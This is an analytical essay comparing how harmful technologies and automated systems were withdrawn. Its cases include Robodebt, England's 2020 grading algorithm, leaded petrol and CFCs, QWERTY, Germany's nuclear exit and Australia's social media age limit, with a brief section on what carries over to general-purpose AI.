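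A-level results came out on 13 August. Pupils protested, and the government abandoned the policy within days. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), each pupil's final grade was the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, so the reversal lowered nobody's grade. More generous grades are less useful to universities and employers, but that drawback was unlikely to provoke protests.

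### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared recipients' reported earnings with tax office data, but its staff treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. This account comes from the overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

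Under Robodebt, the department told recipients to explain the discrepancy online. Some didn't respond, and others confirmed the total for the year without knowing how the department would use it. The system then divided the total evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's actual income.

Suppose benefit recipients can earn A$200 a fortnight before losing any benefit, and then lose 50 cents for each further dollar. A woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, and for the remaining 13 fortnights she has no earnings and correctly receives A$600 a fortnight in benefit. She owes nothing, but the system averages her A$20,800 income over the whole year, which gives A$800 a fortnight. It then calculates that her benefit should have been A$300 lower in each of the 13 fortnights, a debt of A$3,900.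 A 10% penalty brings the demand to A$4,290.

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which many welfare recipients don't have. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission noted in Austaxpolicy (2023) that averaging works badly for students, for example, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Recipients also found the debts hard to disprove. The department went back about five years, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. It left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

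An Australian Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. It later cancelled the debts based on income averaging and refunded what it had collected. The New Daily (2023) put the 2020 settlement with victims at A$1.2 billion. According to BTW Media, this consisted of refunds, cancelled debts and a A$112 million compensation fund, which also had to cover legal costs.

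### The chances to stop it

Officials had reason to doubt the scheme before it began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for the cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said no legislation was necessary. The Royal Commission pointed out that Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received their benefits, which would certainly have met opposition.

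In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, a clear warning that the full system would probably use averaging against most of the people it targeted. The department launched the system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots.

By the end of 2016 the press and public were criticising the scheme heavily, and in January 2017 the department paused it. Officials used the pause to improve recipients' experience of the system, but they kept using averaging. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed.

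The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred. The Anti-Corruption Commission didn't refer the two officials for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to its investigators were not admissible in a criminal court.

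*Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* (Schneider, 2023) reports that tribunals ruled against averaging in numerous individual appeals. A successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but left the method in use for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the government publish important rulings of this kind and bring them to senior officials' attention.

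The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised in June 2020 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). The Royal Commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, 2023).

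### What differed between the two cases

Both governments had been warned, so the warnings alone don't explain why one acted so much sooner. But the Australian warning was legal advice, and acting on it became more expensive the longer officials waited. If a department raises A$30 million of unlawful debts a month, admitting the mistake puts A$30 million in doubt after one month and more than A$1 billion after three years. Ofqual's algorithm had produced only one set of A-level grades when the government dropped it.

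English pupils all learned their grades on the same morning, and their schools knew what grades teachers had submitted. The pupils also had friends in the same position, parents who voted and university places at stake within weeks. The several hundred thousand people harmed by Robodebt received their letters separately over several years, and many could not tell whether the debt was real. They did organise, notably through a campaign called Not My Debt, but they were poorer, and ministers had spent years talking about welfare cheats.

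The Australian government also had a financial reason to keep Robodebt. It expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly through Robodebt. The British government saved nothing comparable by giving pupils lower grades.

Both countries had an older method available, but only England's could cover every case, because teachers' grades were already on file. Australian officials could have gone back to manual reviews, but at 20,000 a year, the 866,857 possible overpayments in the original plan would have taken 43 years. Manual reviews were adequate for finding real debts but could not deliver the savings in the budget.

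Those savings were illusory. The scheme cost an estimated A$971 million to run and wind up, and left the government about A$565 million worse off, according to figures from the Royal Commission's report read out by Shorten, a minister in the next government. Expected savings can therefore keep a system going even if it is losing money.

Two cases can't show how much each difference between them mattered, but in Australia the difficulty of ending the scheme was mainly political. The department managed to pause the system in January 2017, so the obstacle wasn't technical. Public exposure wasn't enough to end the scheme either, since it continued for almost three years after heavy criticism.

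Dishonesty among officials only partly explains why Robodebt lasted, so the case may be relevant to algorithms in general. Dishonesty clearly mattered in 2017, when an honest answer to the Ombudsman might have ended the scheme, but many other people kept it going without any finding of corruption against them. The Royal Commission also criticised four oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman's office and the appeals tribunal, for failing to hinder it.

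### Other cancelled systems

To find out why governments give up automated systems, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, collected 61 examples from Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America. They asked experts for cases they knew of and searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. Most systems had more than one recorded reason for ending:

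| Reason for pausing or cancelling | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |
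| Other | 5 |

Only 31 of the 61 cases involved systems that had gone beyond a pilot into real use. Another 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many on facial recognition, so they are weak evidence about withdrawal. Among the 31, investigative or critical media coverage played a part in 17 cases, and a government review or legal challenge led to cancellation in 18. This suggests agencies rarely end a system already in use without outside pressure.

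*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against public- and private-sector algorithms. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, and the other 16 were still in use. Owners abandoned consumer products faster than systems that organisations used to judge people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to drop than algorithms embedded in a bureaucracy. In Arkansas, for example, officials scrambled to create a new process and train human assessors after courts rejected an algorithm that allocated home care.

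Most owners who abandoned a system chose to do so. Every case that needed a court or regulator to enforce existing law took much longer, often years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care had been cut by an algorithm spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement.

How quickly a government appears to cancel an algorithm depends partly on whether one counts from its launch or its exposure. Oregon had been using an algorithm to screen reports of child abuse for four years when the Associated Press published an investigation, and the state decided to stop using it two weeks later. In England, the launch and the exposure happened on the same day.

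Taking years to cancel a system isn't always a failure either. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested a predictive policing system for four years, commissioned an independent review and then decided not to adopt it.

In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied where an owner abandoned a system already in use, the owner did not reconsider the system's past decisions. England's regrading was one of the few exceptions. Vendors can still sell a rejected product elsewhere. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction system PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica.

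### Studying only the systems that ended

The counts in the table can't show what causes governments to cancel a system. Suppose the press criticises 80 out of 100 harmful systems, and governments cancel a quarter of the systems whether or not the press has criticised them. They would cancel 20 criticised systems and five others. Press criticism would then have come before 80% of cancellations without causing any of them.

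Redden and colleagues' search method makes this problem worse. They relied partly on news reports, so they were more likely to find systems that journalists had criticised than ones an agency had quietly dropped when a contract ran out. They acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and that patterns are hard to establish without public registers of the systems governments use.

Johnson and colleagues partly avoid the problem by including systems still in use. But they chose cases that had attracted a campaign and left enough public documents to study, and they counted a product as abandoned if even one of its many users had dropped it. Their 60% abandonment rate therefore doesn't measure how often harmful algorithms stop being used. Their comparisons of fast and slow cases are more useful, though they come from reading a small number of case histories and can't show how much each factor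 matters.

A better study would start with every automated system a government was using on a given date and follow them all for several years. It would probably find many more systems like Robodebt in 2018, which had known faults and showed no sign of being withdrawn, than a search for cancelled systems would.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Most of these systems used simple rules or statistics. Robodebt's central calculation would fit in a spreadsheet, and one worked example is enough to show why it was wrong. By rejecting the method, a court could cast doubt on every debt that depended on it.

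A language model that assessed benefit claims would be harder to challenge, because it might make different mistakes in different cases. Suppose it wrongly rejected 2% of valid claims, and human staff had wrongly rejected 1%. Auditors who checked 1,000 valid claims decided by each would expect to find about 20 errors by the model and 10 by staff, a gap that could be due to chance. An individual claimant could not notice the difference. Claimants could still challenge the agency for failing to explain its decisions, but the kind of evidence that ended Robodebt would be much harder to gather.

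The incentives carry over better, since they don't depend on how a system reaches its answers. An agency that has promised savings from a language model, uses it on people with little influence and has let its case workers go will have many of the same reasons to continue as the Australian government had. It may have more if the same model also drafts letters and answers the telephone. But an agency can stop using a general-purpose model for one task and keep it for the rest, which should make a single harmful use easier to give up. Johnson and colleagues caution that their account may not fit generative and multi-purpose AI.

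Developers also update AI models far more often than governments rewrite benefit rules, so an agency under criticism can usually point to a newer version. Sometimes an update is the right response. When independent researchers found flaws in a model that several hundred American hospitals used to predict sepsis, its maker, Epic, rebuilt it with different data. But a better model doesn't help if critics object to the use itself. Australian officials spent their 2017 pause improving how Robodebt treated its users, then went back to calculating debts by an unlawful method.

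## Why did leaded petrol take so much longer to withdraw than CFCs?

Robodebt and England's grading algorithm were each used by a single government, but leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans) spread around the world and stayed in use for decades. Both came from research that Thomas Midgley led at General Motors in the 1920s, and both sold well because they were cheap and effective. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs about 22 years after scientists first warned about them, but leaded petrol stayed on sale somewhere in the world for almost a century after the first public warnings.

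### The warnings about lead

Fuel in early car engines tended to burn too soon, which made the engines "knock" and limited their power. In December 1921 Midgley's team found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon prevented this. The additive cost about a penny a gallon, according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005). Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and the next year General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont, which owned part of General Motors, formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell it.

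Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), report that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably linger along busy roads. A Service official suggested experiments, but the director who would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. In December, Midgley admitted that nobody had yet collected experimental data.

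General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. The original contract left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the company could comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later Ethyl gained the right to approve them.

That October, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died (Kovarik counts seven deaths) and 35 others became severely ill, some with hallucinations. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released findings that the public was in little danger. Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial poisons, pointed out that the Bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages and had not let lead dust build up.

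At a government conference in May 1925, an Ethyl representative called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that better motor fuels were essential to civilisation. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, thought companies should have to prove such a substance harmless before selling it. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awaken to the situation". Collingridge described the same problem in 1980.

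Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of university scientists investigated. The committee arranged blood tests and general health checks for 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and after seven months found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer use might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect, and urged Congress to fund further research. Congress never did, and Ethyl resumed sales. The suspension had lasted more than nine months, which suggests that giving up leaded petrol was still practical in 1925.

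### How the industry came to control the research

For the next 40 years, most research on leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, who was a professor at the University of Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe argued that some lead in the body was natural and that it did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. He believed the public's levels were far below that.

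Clair Patterson, a geochemist, was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites when he found that lead from the air, water and his own hair was contaminating his samples. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had therefore mistaken pollution for a natural background. A study that compares garage workers with other city residents can easily miss a harm that affects both groups. Patterson and others later avoided this problem by measuring lead in layers of ice and ocean sediment from before the industrial revolution.

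Patterson lost research funding after he criticised the industry, and Kehoe told a Senate committee in 1966 that leaded petrol was not a public health problem. Evidence of harm kept growing in the 1970s. Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured lead in primary school children's teeth and found that those with more lead did worse at school.

### How lead came out of American petrol

The United States began to remove lead from petrol largely because it ruined a new car part, the catalytic converter. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut other exhaust pollutants by 90%. General Motors wanted to do this with catalytic converters, so most new cars needed unleaded petrol from 1975. The company had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and no longer profited from the lead additive.

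In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refineries to reduce the average lead content of their petrol. Ethyl and DuPont persuaded a court to overturn the order in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed that decision in 1976. It held that the law allowed precautions without proof of actual harm.

The limits on refineries finally took effect in 1979, according to *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003). In 1982 the EPA set a limit of 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol, which it lowered to 0.5 in 1985 and 0.1 in 1986. To make the limits cheaper to meet, it let refineries trade lead credits from late 1982. A refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference to one that used more.

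Suppose a large refinery and a small one each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol with 0.7 grams of lead per gallon, and the limit falls to 0.5. Each has to remove 20 million grams. This costs the large refinery 2 cents a gram and the small one 6 cents, or $1.6 million in total. If the large refinery instead removes all 40 million grams, the total cost is $800,000. It can then sell the small refinery credits for 20 million grams at 4 cents a gram, which leaves both better off while the same amount of lead is removed.

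From 1985 refineries could also save credits for later, when the limit would be tighter. That year they saved credits for 10.6 billion grams of lead. Newell and Rogers conclude that trading and saving credits cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, although the flexibility probably also led to more violations.

The limits on refineries accounted for about 36% of the fall in lead use between 1979 and 1988. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded petrol. A complete ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996, when hardly any was still in use. Aircraft, racing cars and some farm and marine engines could still use it.

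### How governments came to agree on CFCs

CFCs became popular in the 1930s as a safer alternative to refrigerants such as ammonia. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays, insulating foam and air conditioners, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drifted up to the stratosphere and released chlorine there. Each chlorine atom could destroy many molecules of ozone, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation.

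Companies and governments began to respond within a year, although nobody had yet measured any damage. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in aerosols (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Other large companies followed, Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and federal agencies then proposed to phase out non-essential ones. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, called restrictions unwarranted and warned of the cost to an industry with 200,000 jobs, but it promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

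Giving up CFC sprays was fairly easy, but it didn't solve the problem. European governments rejected a ban like the American one, and by the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the American reduction. Scientists had also lowered their forecasts of ozone loss, from 10–15% to 2–4%. With less pressure to replace CFCs, DuPont stopped funding research on alternatives.

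British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, a much larger and faster loss than anyone had predicted. DuPont publicly backed international limits the next year. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to freeze CFC production and then cut it in stages to half its former level. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so that they would gain less by staying out.

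In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In London in 1990, the treaty's member countries replaced its 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries. Rich countries later brought their deadline forward to the start of 1996.

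### Comparing the timelines

The best-known estimate of the harm from leaded petrol is in the UN Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), which put the benefit of ending sales at more than 1.2 million early deaths avoided and $2.45 trillion saved each year. The programme had led the campaign against leaded petrol for 19 years and had an interest in a large figure. But the effect on exposure is well documented. The average blood lead level of American children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Health authorities came to treat a level of 10 as lead poisoning in a child.

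The people harmed by CFCs are harder to count. Extra ultraviolet radiation causes skin cancer and cataracts, but these diseases take years to develop and have other causes. The treaty also prevented much of the damage that scientists feared. The loss of ozone is easier to measure.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First serious public warning | 1924 | 1974 |
| First lasting restriction in the US | 1975, unleaded petrol for new cars (51 years after the warning) | 1975, Oregon's aerosol ban (1 year) |
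| End in the US, with some exemptions | 1996 (72 years) | 1996 (22 years) |
| End worldwide, with some exemptions | 2021 (97 years) | 2010 (36 years) |
| Estimated harm | Over 1.2 million early deaths a year avoided by ending sales, according to UNEP | Ozone loss of up to 6% in the northern winter by 1988 |

Once lasting restrictions began in the United States, both withdrawals took about 21 years. Leaded petrol took longer overall because of two delays, which need separate explanations. Americans waited half a century after 1925 to restrict it again, and other countries kept selling it for another 25 years after the American ban.

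The gap also depends on which warning counts as the first serious one. If we count from Patterson's 1965 article, the American withdrawal of leaded petrol took 31 years, only nine more than for CFCs. Patterson and the two chemists also gave their warnings when public concern about pollution was growing, and the EPA, founded in 1970, regulated both products. No such agency existed when Henderson gave his warning in 1925. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the period more than the products.

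### Were substitutes too expensive?

Midgley claimed in 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to science that could prevent knocking well enough for motorists. Rosner and Markowitz credit lead with making the modern car possible. Kovarik disputes that it was necessary, showing that other companies were already selling petrol blended with benzene to prevent knocking, that alcohol worked too, and that Midgley had written about both in 1922. A Standard Oil executive privately described benzene blends in 1925 as equal or superior to leaded petrol at preventing knocking.

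Kovarik gives convincing evidence that alternatives existed and that the companies knew about them. The evidence doesn't establish what the alternatives would have cost across the whole American market, and one of them, benzene, is itself toxic. Newell and Rogers say refiners chose lead because it was cheaper than alcohol additives and because people didn't know its dangers. The first reason is plausible, but the warnings of the 1920s contradict the second.

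Cost is also a poor explanation for the difference between lead and CFCs. In the 1980s the EPA put the real cost of replacing lead at less than 2 cents a gallon, or under $10 a year for a driver who used 500 gallons. DuPont expected CFC substitutes to cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, but this mattered little to most buyers because CFCs were such a small part of the final product's price. If a $600 refrigerator contained $3 worth of CFCs, a tenfold increase would add $27 to its price, or less than 5%.

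Who could profit from the substitute mattered more. Refineries could replace lead by changing how they processed oil, so a company that sold only lead additives had little to gain from the switch, but chemical companies could sell the replacements for CFCs. DuPont made both lead additives and CFCs, and it went to court against limits on lead a decade before it supported limits on CFCs. Public attitudes had changed in the meantime, which may also explain the difference, but the comparison suggests that DuPont's position depended on what it could sell next.

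Some oil refiners also came to support regulation. Loeb notes in *Leading the Charge* that many had opposed limits on lead since the 1920s but objected in 1981 and 1982 when the Reagan administration planned to relax them. According to Newell and Rogers, several large refiners had already invested in removing lead and saw an advantage in making their smaller competitors do the same.

Substitutes can bring their own problems. DuPont's first replacements for CFCs included HCFCs, which also damage ozone, though less. Multinational Monitor (1990) compared the new name to "Ethyl", which had avoided the word "lead". Other replacements, the HFCs, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

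### Producers and existing equipment

Companies can coordinate more easily when there are few of them, whether they want to withdraw a product or protect it. Fewer than half a dozen large producers dominated the CFC business, which made a treaty easier to negotiate. Only a few companies made tetraethyl lead too, and in the 1920s this helped them agree on a defence and pay for the research behind it.

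More companies had to change their equipment to withdraw leaded petrol than to withdraw CFCs. The United States had more than 300 refineries in 1981, and many small ones lacked the machinery to replace lead cheaply. This helps explain why the EPA phased in its limits and allowed trading, but not why the country did nothing for the previous half-century.

Existing equipment also depended on both products. The EPA delayed a complete ban on leaded petrol partly because it believed that some older engines needed a little lead to prevent valve damage. Billions of dollars' worth of refrigerators and air conditioners ran on CFCs. In both cases regulators changed new equipment first and let the old wear out. Existing equipment slowed the final stages of both withdrawals, so it can't account for much of the difference between them.

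### Visible harm and control of the evidence

The visibility of the harm does not fully explain why governments withdrew CFCs faster than leaded petrol. The ozone hole frightened the public and revived the negotiations, but the first restrictions on CFCs came ten years before anyone reported a hole. The deaths in New Jersey were at least as visible, and newspapers reported them for weeks. But they drew attention to the workers who made the additive, so Ethyl could promise safer factories and resume sales, while the slower poisoning of people who breathed exhaust fumes went unnoticed.

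The lead industry's control of the evidence better explains the long American delay. The industry paid for nearly all the research on leaded petrol, and Kehoe's results gave regulators no reason to look further. CFC producers also funded research, giving $3–5 million to academic scientists in the 1970s, but they were never the only funders. The National Academy of Sciences did its own reviews, and government-led flights over Antarctica in 1987 found strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. DuPont couldn't prevent the publication of these results, though its scientists could check them.

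The 1926 committee had already described the kind of slow harm to look for, so regular government studies would have given researchers a good chance of finding it before the 1960s. Independent research might still not have ended leaded petrol in the 1930s. Patterson had to develop new methods to keep stray lead out of his samples, and studies of lead's effects on children's learning came later still.

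### What the treaty added

The Montreal Protocol helps explain the difference outside the United States. No comparable treaty covered leaded petrol, so countries gave it up one at a time. Most of Europe had banned it by 2000, and 25 African countries agreed to a phase-out in 2001. By the time UNEP's campaign began in 2002, the largest economies had mostly stopped using it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

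In one respect, leaded petrol should have been easier than CFCs to end without a treaty. Lead mainly harms people who live near traffic, so a country that bans leaded petrol gets most of the benefit. CFCs damage the ozone layer for everyone, wherever they are emitted. When the United States restricted CFC aerosols on its own, its producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, and other countries' emissions continued.

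A country can benefit from a ban and still struggle to pay for it. The World Bank estimated in 1996 that the health savings from ending leaded petrol were worth more than ten times the cost. A government with an old refinery has to find the money for new equipment at once, while the benefits go to millions of people over many years. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries helped to pay such costs because they needed poorer countries to stop using CFCs too, but they had much less at stake in the petrol sold in countries such as Algeria.

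The treaty's success also depended on when governments made it. By 1990 the large producers had accepted that CFCs would be phased out and were preparing to sell replacements. A treaty on leaded petrol in 1930 would have faced united opposition from the industry, with very little evidence of harm to the public to support it.

### How far do DuPont's interests explain Montreal?

Historians and participants disagree about why DuPont changed its mind. DuPont later told Congress it had decided to phase out CFCs "voluntarily and unilaterally" because of the science. Greenpeace argued in *Du Pont* that the chemical industry had always planned to control the market for replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont's commercial interests were essential, along with the political shock of the ozone hole and the threat of strict American regulation.

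DuPont had good commercial reasons to support a treaty. After the aerosol restrictions, American producers could make more CFCs than they could sell, and inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for over a decade. Substitutes promised higher profits, but hardly anyone would buy them while cheap CFCs remained available, so only governments could create a market for them. An international treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors, which American regulation alone would not do. Some observers have pointed to expiring patents as a further motive, but company officials denied it.

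Profit alone doesn't seem to explain DuPont's support for regulation. CFCs were already a poor business around 1980, yet the company gave up its research on substitutes instead of asking for regulation. The science doesn't fully explain the timing either, since DuPont came out for limits in 1986, a year before the Antarctic flights. By then its own scientists had calculated that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone, and the company expected strict American regulation if it did nothing. Most likely, the ozone hole forced DuPont to choose, and the prospect of selling substitutes made it willing to accept limits.

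DuPont didn't get everything it wanted from the CFC phase-out, which it would have preferred to spread over 20 to 30 years. The electronics industry switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for a DuPont product. Congress taxed the windfall profits made as CFCs became scarce, and it restricted HCFCs. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such predictions. The next year its executives urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out, and American production ended six months before the July 1996 date.

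### Wide use did not prevent withdrawal

Wide adoption made leaded petrol harder to withdraw in practical terms, but it did not decide the outcome. Lead was in about 90% of American petrol for decades, and engines designed for high-octane fuel gave drivers a reason to keep buying it, much like the increasing returns in Arthur's model. Yet Ethyl resumed sales after 1925, when the product was new and would have been easier to withdraw, and the EPA began to phase it out in the 1970s, just after lead use had peaked. By 1986 the lead content of American petrol had fallen by more than 98%.

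By the time leaded petrol was withdrawn, car makers needed unleaded fuel, independent scientists had evidence of harm, and a government agency had the power to act. Similar conditions helped to end the use of CFCs. Widespread use made both withdrawals slower and more expensive, but the companies that profited from lead were a greater obstacle than the number of people who used it. Withdrawal couldn't undo all the damage from the delay, since lead from old exhaust fumes remains in city soil, where children can still come into contact with it.

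## How far do historical comparisons support the fear of lock-in?

People who worry about lock-in are more likely to cite the QWERTY keyboard than leaded petrol or CFCs, because it has long outlived the typewriter. Other useful comparisons are Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations, which were very expensive infrastructure, and Australia's attempt to keep children off social media, which almost all of them used habitually.

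### The QWERTY keyboard

Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist hit keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce jamming. Remington, an arms manufacturer, took over production in 1873 and finished the layout.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), describes the typewriter industry's adoption of QWERTY as a case of lock-in. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and some rival typewriters had no typebars to jam. Several of these rivals used the "Ideal" layout, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

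David gives three causes for QWERTY's lock-in. First, people developed touch typing on Remington's keyboard, so a machine was worth more to an employer if typists already knew its layout, and a layout was worth more to a typist if employers owned machines that used it. Second, each new QWERTY user made the system cheaper for the others as a result. Third, manufacturers could change their keys at little cost, but typists could not easily replace a skill they had spent months learning, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

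This explains why one layout won, but David also claimed that the market had chosen the "wrong system". August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing on it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They pointed out that Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's expert on such studies, and argued that the Navy had compared its groups of typists in a way that favoured his keyboard. They put more trust in a 1956 government study, in which typists needed more than 25 days of training to regain their old speed.

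David's explanation for why employers didn't retrain their typists is also hard to reconcile with the Navy's figure. He argued that a firm had little reason to pay for a skill that typists could take to another employer. But suppose retraining costs $500 and the employer recovers that in ten days, a gain of $50 a day. A typist who stays for 250 working days after retraining brings in $12,000 more than the retraining cost, even if she then leaves. It seems much more likely that the Navy's figure was far too high than that thousands of employers missed this profit.

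Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) distinguishes the modest claim that the past influences the future from the stronger claim that it locks people into choices that no longer suit them. QWERTY supports the modest claim, since computers still use a layout designed around typebars, but it is poor evidence for lock-in because nobody has shown convincingly that a much better layout lost. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) finds that in 1873 QWERTY was close to the best available solution to a serious but temporary problem. If so, the layout was less of an accident than David suggested, though it still outlived that problem.

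These doubts matter because David's article became the standard example for a branch of economics, as Lewin (2001) notes in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets and never saw participants stay with an inferior product. They concluded that the danger of lock-in lay "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace" (quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). But a laboratory market is a weak test of lock-in that depends on skills people take months to learn. How often such lock-in occurs remains open, and David himself wrote that his story could not settle the question.

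### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Nuclear power has most of the features that Collingridge thought made a decision hard to correct, including large units, long lead times and heavy capital spending. In 2010 Germany had 17 reactors, which produced about 22% of its electricity. It closed the last of them in April 2023.

Opposition to nuclear power in Germany began building in the 1970s. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the anti-nuclear movement helped create the Green party, which entered the national government in 1998. In 2002 that government passed a law that banned new reactors and limited how much electricity each existing one could still produce. Angela Merkel's government weakened the law in 2010 by giving the reactors an average of 12 more years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, her government reversed course, and parliament closed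 eight reactors that summer and required the rest to close by the end of 2022. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine kept the last three running until 15 April 2023.

The accident can't fully explain the decision, since Japan itself began restarting reactors in 2015. Germany also had a large, organised movement against nuclear power and a recent exit law to return to. The electricity companies were influential enough to win the 2010 extension and later received about €2.4 billion in compensation, but they couldn't prevent the exit.

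Germany's nuclear phase-out also caused harm. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated how power stations would have operated if the reactors closed after Fukushima had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, at a cost to society of €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Even the lower figure for a single year exceeds the electricity companies' total compensation.

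The estimate depends on how one values a life, and critics of nuclear power can reply that nobody knows the chance of a severe accident precisely. But Jarvis and his colleagues conclude that a government would have to overestimate that risk considerably to think the exit worthwhile. Germany's use of coal fell over the period as wind and solar power grew, but it could have fallen faster with the reactors running.

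In April 2023, 59% of respondents to a poll for the broadcaster ARD said Germany's exit from nuclear power was wrong. By then, operators had spent years preparing to close the last reactors and were already dismantling older ones. A withdrawal can therefore also become hard to reverse.

### Australia's age limit for social media

A government-commissioned study found that 96% of Australian children aged 10 to 15 used social media, according to the editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The law does not punish children or parents, and children may still watch whatever a platform shows without an account.

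The country's online safety regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, shortly before the law took effect and again about three months afterwards. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports these changes:

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
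| Children who used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
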